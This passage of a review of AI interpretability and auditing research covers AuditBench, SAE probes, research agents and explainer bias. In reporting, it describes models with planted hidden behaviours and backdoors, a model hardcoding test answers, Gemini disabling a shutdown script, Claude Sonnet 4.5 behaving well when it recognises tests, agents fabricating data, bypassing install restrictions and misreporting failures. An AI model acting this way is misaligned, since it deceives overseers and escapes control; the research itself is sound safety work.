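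The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a judge model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was correct. The team ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and condition, 11,648 in total.

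Three of the tools get text out of the model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool came in a plain form, where the agent writes the inputs, and an automated form, where a helper model writes a varied batch of inputs and returns all the results.

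| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, plain | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools don't read activations at all. The agent could also try five tools that do: steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the model:

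| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions penalized? | Five internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | No | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| From conversations | No | Within one percentage point |
| From documents | Yes | 3.5 points lower |
| From conversations | Yes | 3.8 points lower |

Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the best of the five methods, and each did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAE features and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

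Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all from the two types in which training did not penalize confessions. Six of those 12 are among the 14 models in the first row, which is a reason to discount even that row's gain. One of the six is the paper's main success for SAEs, a model that criticizes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with SAE features and in 14 with activation oracles. Automated prefilling and automated text completion, which don't need activations, each led to 15.

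Automated text completion owes its high average to the models that learned from documents. On those, it succeeded 86.6% of the time without the penalty for confessing and 82.6% with it. Since all four types have the same number of models, its average on the models that learned from conversations must be about

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%

A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will tend to write more such documents when it continues raw text. The tool therefore comes close to reading the training data. On the hardest type, models that learned from conversations and had a penalty for confessing, nothing worked well. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. With 14 models and 16 runs each, chance can account for a difference that small, because the standard error of a success rate near 22% is up to

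√(0.22 × 0.78 / 224) = 2.8 percentage points

The two small drops in the table could be chance for the same reason.

The success rates also include lucky guesses. If an agent made ten independent guesses, each with a hypothetical 5% chance of being right, it would succeed in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of its investigations without learning anything. The agent had ten guesses with every tool, so the comparison between tools is fair. But a developer who received one correct guess and nine wrong ones would still have to do most of the work of identifying the fault.

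### Good tools that don't help the agent

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations for it.

Agents sometimes don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On behaviours that the automated version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Prefilling is meant to push the model into producing something unusual, but agents often started its response with words it would probably have produced anyway.

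A tool can also distract. Agents that read summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of their runs, they used their questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, they identified a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong, but they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

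The agent may also have the evidence and fail to see what it means, as happened in SAEScientist-Bench. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the fault, but the agents asked it general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents reported flattery.

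Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a stronger agent might close some of this gap, and training can too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 to audit models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. At first they rewarded it for alarming findings or for naming the behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This worked, but the auditor kept its false positives low only after they added models with no hidden behaviour. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0, and the improvement carried over to AuditBench's models. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure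 how often an agent would report one that isn't there.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor with a model's weights from before and after a round of training can look at what changed. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron in the second part of their study. Their test models included some with backdoors, where a cue in the prompt switches on a hidden behaviour. Others had become broadly harmful after training on one narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In each case, Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour and used them to build auditing methods that detect the behaviour from the weights. They also report that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did. If this holds generally, an auditor can reuse descriptions of the original model's neurons instead of labelling every new version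 from scratch.

Their other case study is a better argument for looking inside a model. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks, and check the result by asking it questions. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone this "unlearning" and concluded that most of the methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The more general methods appear to work somewhat like a backdoor. An auditor who only asked questions would see low scores and might conclude that the model no longer knew the answers.

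Both case studies depend on having the right pair of models. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have the weights of either one. Even with both models, trained classifiers usually detect a known problem such as harmful text better than the neurons do.

### When a simple classifier beats an SAE

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar result with SAEs in 2025, and it changed the team's plans. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. They chose the task of recognizing harmful requests, including ones that a jailbreak disguises. The simple method is a linear probe, which multiplies every number in the activation h by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with only k features from the SAE's list z:

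linear probe: score = w · h + c

SAE probe: score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + c

The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

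The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of h also did worse, which suggests the SAE discards some of the information needed.

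SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the team then fixed the data. They admit that fixing the data biased the comparison somewhat against SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned these differences. But they think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. Other groups had also reported poor results for SAEs on probing, unlearning and steering. The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. It gave them lower priority but kept them for exploratory work.

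Marks objected to using the experiment to judge SAEs, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into concepts might not make a better classifier. A classifier that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify. He thinks the result is more evidence that this kind of task rarely needs interpretability than evidence about SAEs in particular.

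Marks would rather test whether people can use their understanding of the features. In one of his earlier experiments, a classifier guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The researchers removed the features they recognized as related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he doesn't think this undermines the general argument, since there may be faults for which nobody can collect the right examples.

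A linear probe also requires someone to suspect harmful intent before collecting examples of it, and an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. DeepMind's result is therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known problem when labelled data exist, but less direct evidence about using them to search for unknown problems. AuditBench tests that kind of search, and SAE features helped little there either.

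### Start with the simplest method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the same team published in December 2025, turns these lessons into a general policy. It argues that researchers can easily fool themselves when they measure progress by how well an SAE reconstructs activations, because nobody knows how a given error affects anything people want to do. Nanda and colleagues want researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety and then an objective task that stands in for it, such as extracting a model's hidden aim. They recommend starting with the methods that take the least effort, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

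Two of their examples concern faults that nobody planted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's reasoning and didn't need to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

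In the other example, reading activations was essential. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The 8% figure is somewhat uncertain because steering can have side effects. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so the researchers had to work out which ones had changed how the model interpreted the situation. Still, the 0% was misleading, and running more of the same tests would have given the same result.

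Lindsey disagrees with part of the policy. His team explores freely and finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end, but not for guiding the exploration. Nanda and colleagues accept that this approach has worked for him, partly because his team is among the first to see inside each new model and can expect to find something.

### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer

Nanda and colleagues want ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as "one bet among several", but they think one more researcher would usually achieve more elsewhere. Their reasons include the persistent reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders and components that take over when others fail, like GPT-2's backup name movers.

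Much of their disappointment is with SAEs, which Cammarata thinks were a detour. In his account, the field began by studying the network's own neurons and circuits, gave up when these looked hopelessly tangled, and turned to building approximations. If old architectures and weak tools caused most of the tangle, the poor results show that the approximations failed but are little evidence against studying neurons and circuits directly. This is reasonable, and the results of Tigges and colleagues make neurons look more promising than they did in 2025. But neurons still need to undergo the same comparison, and in Shone and Dunlap's tests the main advantage of neurons over trained tools was that they needed no training.

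The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to this comparison. It argues that interpretability tools take a lot of resources, and that comparing them with less demanding methods that don't look inside the model favors whatever works best today, whether or not it produces any understanding. Readers of the DeepMind post similarly complained that curiosity has led to many important discoveries whose uses nobody could have foreseen. These objections have some merit, but testing for usefulness conflicts less with seeking understanding than the critics suggest. An auditing game tests understanding, and Nanda and colleagues would also accept as a test any prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out false.

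The better argument is that simple methods that are good enough now could stop working on more capable models, just when developers need an alternative. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the model wrote down what confused it, which a more capable model might not do. This justifies preparing other tools in advance, but it doesn't show that a complete account of the network is the right one. Marks, who is more hopeful about interpretability than many of its critics, doubts that exhaustive and precise explanations would make much more possible than rough ones. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

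### Are planted faults too easy to find?

All of the auditing results depend on planted faults resembling real ones. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of training on a single subject, which can leave obvious marks. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between a model's activations before and after such training, and it identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A fault that develops gradually, alongside everything else a model learns, may not leave such a concentrated trace. Tools that compare two versions of a model, like Shone and Dunlap's, could therefore perform better on planted faults than on real ones.

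AuditBench shows how much it matters how a behaviour is planted. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. A benchmark built only from the easiest type would have made the internal tools look helpful. Nobody knows which type is closest to a future model with a real hidden aim, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types. For similar reasons, Nanda and colleagues hold research on deliberately constructed models to a higher standard than research on real ones.

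Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Developers don't normally train a model to deny its faults, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery without any tools. Scoring can add to the difficulty, because an agent gets no credit for reporting the real quirks Llama had before any faults were planted.

Faults that arise by themselves avoid these problems, but investigators' answers can't be checked until someone has traced the cause in another way. Anthropic traced Opus 4.6's habit of replying in Russian to badly translated training examples. A developer could keep the affected versions of its models, record the causes it confirmed, and give the models to new investigators who haven't been told those causes. There would be far fewer than 56 of these models, but each would have a fault produced by ordinary training.

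## What must be in place before interpretability research can be left to AI?

In most tests so far, people chose the question and knew the answer, because they had planted the fault, built the circuit or taken the answer from published work. An AI that does interpretability research without close supervision needs another way to find out when it is wrong. It also needs tools, money and protection against chance findings, which are a risk because a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give it more than 100,000 features to interpret.

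### A result that a machine can check

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check a proof or run the code. Interpretability could arguably have a similar check, because anyone who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do. Developers could therefore reward an AI for inventing methods that improve these predictions, without deciding in advance whether a good explanation consists of neurons, features or circuits.

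In this scheme, a research agent invents a method and applies it to the subject model once, much as people train an SAE once and then reuse it. A second agent uses the results on prediction tasks that the research agent has never seen. It also attempts the same tasks without the method, and a program compares the two attempts. In its simplest form,

reward = gain in accuracy + w × computing power saved

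Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and cuts the computing needed from 100 units to 40. If w is 0.001, the reward is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16.

The tasks have to be easy to mark but take a lot of compute to solve by running the model repeatedly. One task could be to find which of the worked examples in a prompt contributes most to the right answer, or to predict how well the model would do with the best possible prompt. Researchers can find the answers once by brute-force search, then use them to score any number of methods. The tasks should be hidden from the agent, because an agent that knew them could train a separate classifier for each and learn nothing general about the network.

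Claims about the effects of ablating a component or steering with a feature fit this scheme well, as does the search for a backdoor that another team has planted. Feature labels fit less well. A program can compute their scores, but features of an untrained network can also score highly.

The scheme is least suited to some of the questions auditors most need help with, such as whether a model is pursuing a long-term goal. Nobody has an answer key for that question, and using a judge model's opinion instead would let the research agent learn the judge's weaknesses. Some methods might still transfer. For example, a method that helps predict how well a model could do with a better prompt might also help distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure. But if all the tasks involve short texts, there is little reason to expect the winning method to detect a goal that shows only in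 much longer ones.

The reward also doesn't require an explanation, so the winning method could be a collection of opaque networks that predict the subject model's behaviour. These would be useful, but people would then have more networks to explain. The argument is therefore convincing for better prediction tools, but much less so for explanations that a person can follow and check.

### A place to run experiments

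Good checks are of little use if the agent can't run experiments properly. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with Scribe, the company's agent for running experiments. In one trial, Scribe was given a DNA model called Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked only to find interesting features. It found a feature for ribosomal RNA already reported in the Evo 2 preprint. In another trial, it located neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi.

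The most helpful tool was a notebook, a document in which the agent runs code in small pieces while the model stays loaded in memory. When an agent runs a complete script instead, a trivial error can force it to reload everything. Agents also tended to leave behind many nearly identical scripts, whereas a notebook keeps an experiment's code, results and comments together for a reviewer. But agents can use a notebook to bypass security settings. Some that weren't allowed to install software from the command line did so through the notebook, so the whole environment has to be sealed off.

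The harder problem is judging when an experiment is finished and whether to believe its result. A coding agent can check its work by running a test suite, but a research agent has to judge when to accept that there is no effect. Goodfire found its agents too optimistic. They made up data when a bug or a blocked download delayed them, and called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal". They also highlighted the one input in 100 that worked, and accepted "miraculous" results of 100% accuracy that came from their own errors.

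Goodfire's remedy is to have a second model, a critic, review the finished experiment or interrupt it while it is running. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code by Claude Sonnet 4. The post gives examples but no figures, so it doesn't show how many errors the critics miss.

Agents also lack background that a team takes for granted, such as which ideas it tried and abandoned months ago. But they have some knowledge of nearly every subject. An agent will recognize the DNA triplets TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a protein, which a machine-learning specialist might miss.

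When agents choose their next experiments based on earlier results, a false result can misdirect all the experiments that follow. Goodfire is fairly unconcerned about the growing number of unreviewed experiments because people can ignore them and carry on, whereas a team gets stuck with unreviewed software once later code depends on it. That reasoning applies only as long as people decide what to do next.

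### Have newer models outgrown these faults?

Goodfire expects many of these faults to disappear as models improve, and some evidence supports this. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. Many of the expired findings concerned simple failures, such as miscounting letters.

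Poor research judgement has lasted longer. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and judges their output by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It made the same mistake as in Goodfire's miraculous results, despite being a much stronger model.

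In that October evaluation, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard.

Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, so the scores don't measure interpretability skills. A high score also doesn't mean most of the work is done, because someone still has to find the parts that are wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could act on.

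Two other results fit this pattern. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own work. Agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents also completed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Developers can therefore hand over well-defined parts of interpretability now, such as running a patching experiment that someone has designed, but a person still needs to choose the experiment and interpret surprising results.

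### Thousands of findings by chance

The SAE in SAEScientist-Bench has 131,072 features. Suppose an agent tests whether each one is more active on legal text than on other text, and accepts any difference that chance would produce no more than 5% of the time. Even if none of the features has anything to do with law, the agent will report about

131,072 × 0.05 ≈ 6,550

legal features. Now suppose that 1,000 features really do respond to legal text and that the test detects 80% of them. The agent finds 800 real ones and about 6,500 false ones, so only 11% of its findings are true. An explainer could still write a plausible label for each of the others.

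A strict remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 131,072, or about 0.0000004. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but misses many weaker effects. A less strict method limits the share of false findings. The agent sorts the features by p-value, meaning the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. It then finds the largest k for which

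p-value of feature k ≤ (k / 131,072) × 0.05

and reports the first k features. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the reported features will be false. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent already corrects for the number of tests, but few agents do so unprompted.

The control also has to be large enough. One way to get a p-value is to shuffle the "legal" and "other" tags on the texts and count how often the shuffled data give as strong a result. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, and about 1,300 of the 131,072 features would reach it by chance. Reaching the strict threshold takes about 2.6 million shuffles, which is feasible because the agent can reuse the activations it has recorded.

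Repeating the test on new text is simpler and removes most of the false findings. If the agent retests its 7,300 candidates, about 640 real features and 325 false ones pass, so 66% of the findings are true. A third round raises this to 97%. But retesting removes only errors due to chance. If all the legal texts are also unusually long, a feature that responds to length will pass every time.

These corrections work only if someone knows how many tests the agent ran. At a 5% significance threshold, an agent that tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one significant result, and it may report only that one. The environment should log every test, including abandoned ones. The same applies when many agents work on one question. Goodfire recommends this because a single useful insight can justify the whole effort, and it is a good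 way to get ideas, but if 20 agents each test a false idea at that threshold, on average one will confirm it. If all the agents agree, they may only share a mistake, as could happen in MechEvalAgent's replications.

Agents may also need prompting to consider that there is nothing to find. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) had thousands of scientists rate research ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect is absent) without being asked, whereas people do so more freely. The papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. If interpretability agents behave the same way, their instructions should require a null hypothesis for each experiment.

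### An explainer that understands the model and tells the truth

Statistics can show that a feature responds to something, but the explainer still has to recognize what that something is. As Paulo and colleagues pointed out, this gets harder as the subject model becomes more capable. A developer that wants to explain its best model may have no stronger model to use as the explainer.

The judge has to be capable too. EleutherAI found that larger and smaller judge models scored the same explanation differently. A weak judge may fail to apply a subtle but correct explanation, and so give a higher score to a simpler, less accurate one.

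This matters more once developers train the explainer on the scores, as Transluce did and as Paulo and colleagues suggest. For example, a neuron might fire on "bank" when it means the side of a river, except in place names. If the judge keeps misapplying the exception, the accurate description might score 0.70 and "rivers and water" 0.80. Training then makes descriptions like the second more likely. Over many neurons, the explainer learns to write descriptions that the judge applies easily or favors, whether or not they are true.

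Even random errors by the judge cause trouble when someone keeps only the best of many attempts. Let each score be the description's true quality plus an independent error, with both normally distributed. The expected result is

true advantage = score advantage × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and scoring error vary equally, a description that scores 20 points above average is only about 10 points better than average. Training can't exploit random errors for long, because they have no consistent direction. A consistent bias is worse because the explainer can learn to exploit it, as Rosu and Wang's auditor did when it learned to manufacture alarming results.

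Current judges have such biases. Queen and Zou classified only three findings as stronger than in the original study, and one of them was that judge models favour their own output. An explainer and a judge from the same model family are therefore a poor combination. Evans found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A judge trained on the scientists' ratings did better, but the scientists tended to reward ideas that resembled their own. A judge trained on people's ratings could therefore end up favouring text that pleases people instead of text that pleases a model.

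An explainer might also misreport on purpose, and a score that rewards convincing text wouldn't reveal it. Developers need some checks that the explainer never trains on, such as planted faults or experiments on the subject model. If they use one of these checks for training, they need to replace it.

### Money and attention

If labeling a feature costs $0.01 and having an agent investigate it costs $5, then labeling all 131,072 features of one SAE would cost about $1,300, and investigating them all would cost about $655,000.

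The price of a label is realistic even for a top model. EleutherAI needed about 963 tokens of input and 30 of output per label. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so a label would cost

963 × $0.000008 + 30 × $0.00004 ≈ $0.009

If the model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, this would add $0.04. Cheaper models cost far less. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which has the explainer write labels in a structured language, gives about $0.0034 per feature with GPT-4o and $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini. The published figures cover a wide range:

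| Method | Cost per feature or neuron | Cost of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, one label | $0.0002 | $26 |
| *Semantic Regexes*, GPT-4o | $0.0034 | $446 |
| Assumed price of a label | $0.01 | $1,311 |
| Choi and colleagues, best of 25, both poles | $0.046 | $6,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $51,000 to $223,000 |
| Assumed price of an investigation | $5 | $655,360 |

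The $5 is well above what Parkhamchuk and Payne paid, but their agent studied single features and did not have to write up and repeat a full study. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Testing a label can cost more than writing it. EleutherAI's judge used about 778 input and 12 output tokens for every five passages. At Fable's prices, judging 100 passages per feature would cost about $0.13 per feature, or $17,600 for the whole dictionary. A large company could afford any of these sums. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and at that rate one researcher would spend $655,000 in about four weeks. But an academic group would have to choose its features carefully.

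People's time is scarcer, so review has become the bottleneck. Transluce's expert took 3.6 minutes to describe a neuron. At that speed, one person would need about four years of full-time work to go through 131,072 features, but checking a random sample of 300 labels would take 18 hours. If 30 of those were wrong, the error rate for the whole dictionary would be about 10%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. The sample can't show which of the other labels are wrong, so anyone who wants to act on a particular label still has to check it.

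### From a doctor's question to a correction

Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes spending that human attention differently. The people in his system are experts in the subject that the model advises on and need to know nothing about neural networks. The agenda, published in January 2026, is a plan and not a working system. In his main example, a medical model recommends against surgery for a 72-year-old, and the family doctor asks why. The eight research questions follow the case from there:

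| Stage | What the system would do |
|---|---|
| Form hypotheses | Propose that age lowered the recommendation directly, or that it activated a general "risk" circuit |
| Locate | Trace the components that carried the patient's age in this case |
| Test | Compare a young patient who has many risk factors with an old one who has few |
| Explain | Tell the doctor that age outweighed the patient's strong vital signs |
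| Correct | Try several changes on other cases and propose the one with the fewest side effects |
| Verify | Check that the bias is gone and hasn't returned through the date of birth |
| Detect false statements | Check whether the change made the model invent more |
| Check robustness | Try to bring the bias back with clever prompts or further training |

An agent would choose the tools at each stage. An "investigator" model, trained like a LatentQA decoder, would answer questions about the subject model's activations. Corrections would permanently change the subject model's weights.

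Barez judges an explanation by whether it leads to a successful correction. If the doctor spots an error because of the explanation, and changing the components it names fixes the error, the explanation captured something real. He would test this on models with planted faults, measuring whether experts find more errors with the explanations than without, and how often they mistakenly flag correct answers. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation looks right. But a correction can succeed even if the explanation is wrong, since ordinary fine-tuning often fixes a fault without any explanation.

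One of the proposed checks is also circular. To stop the model from considering a patient's hair colour, the system would adjust the model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. It would then confirm the correction by asking the investigator again. Because the weights were adjusted to produce that answer, it is weak evidence about how the model makes decisions. A real test would be to give the model patients who differ only in hair colour, and Barez's verification stage does include tests of behaviour.

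Permanent corrections also depend on the expert being right. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system concludes that it should have given more weight to the flight and jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight is also a warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs. Correcting the model towards jet lag could pass every check on whether the change worked and still make the model more dangerous.

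Barez acknowledges that experts may be scarce or disagree, that the full process may be too expensive for the largest models, and that separate corrections could combine to cause new problems. Other pathways in a network may also produce the same behaviour after a correction, as GPT-2's backup heads do.
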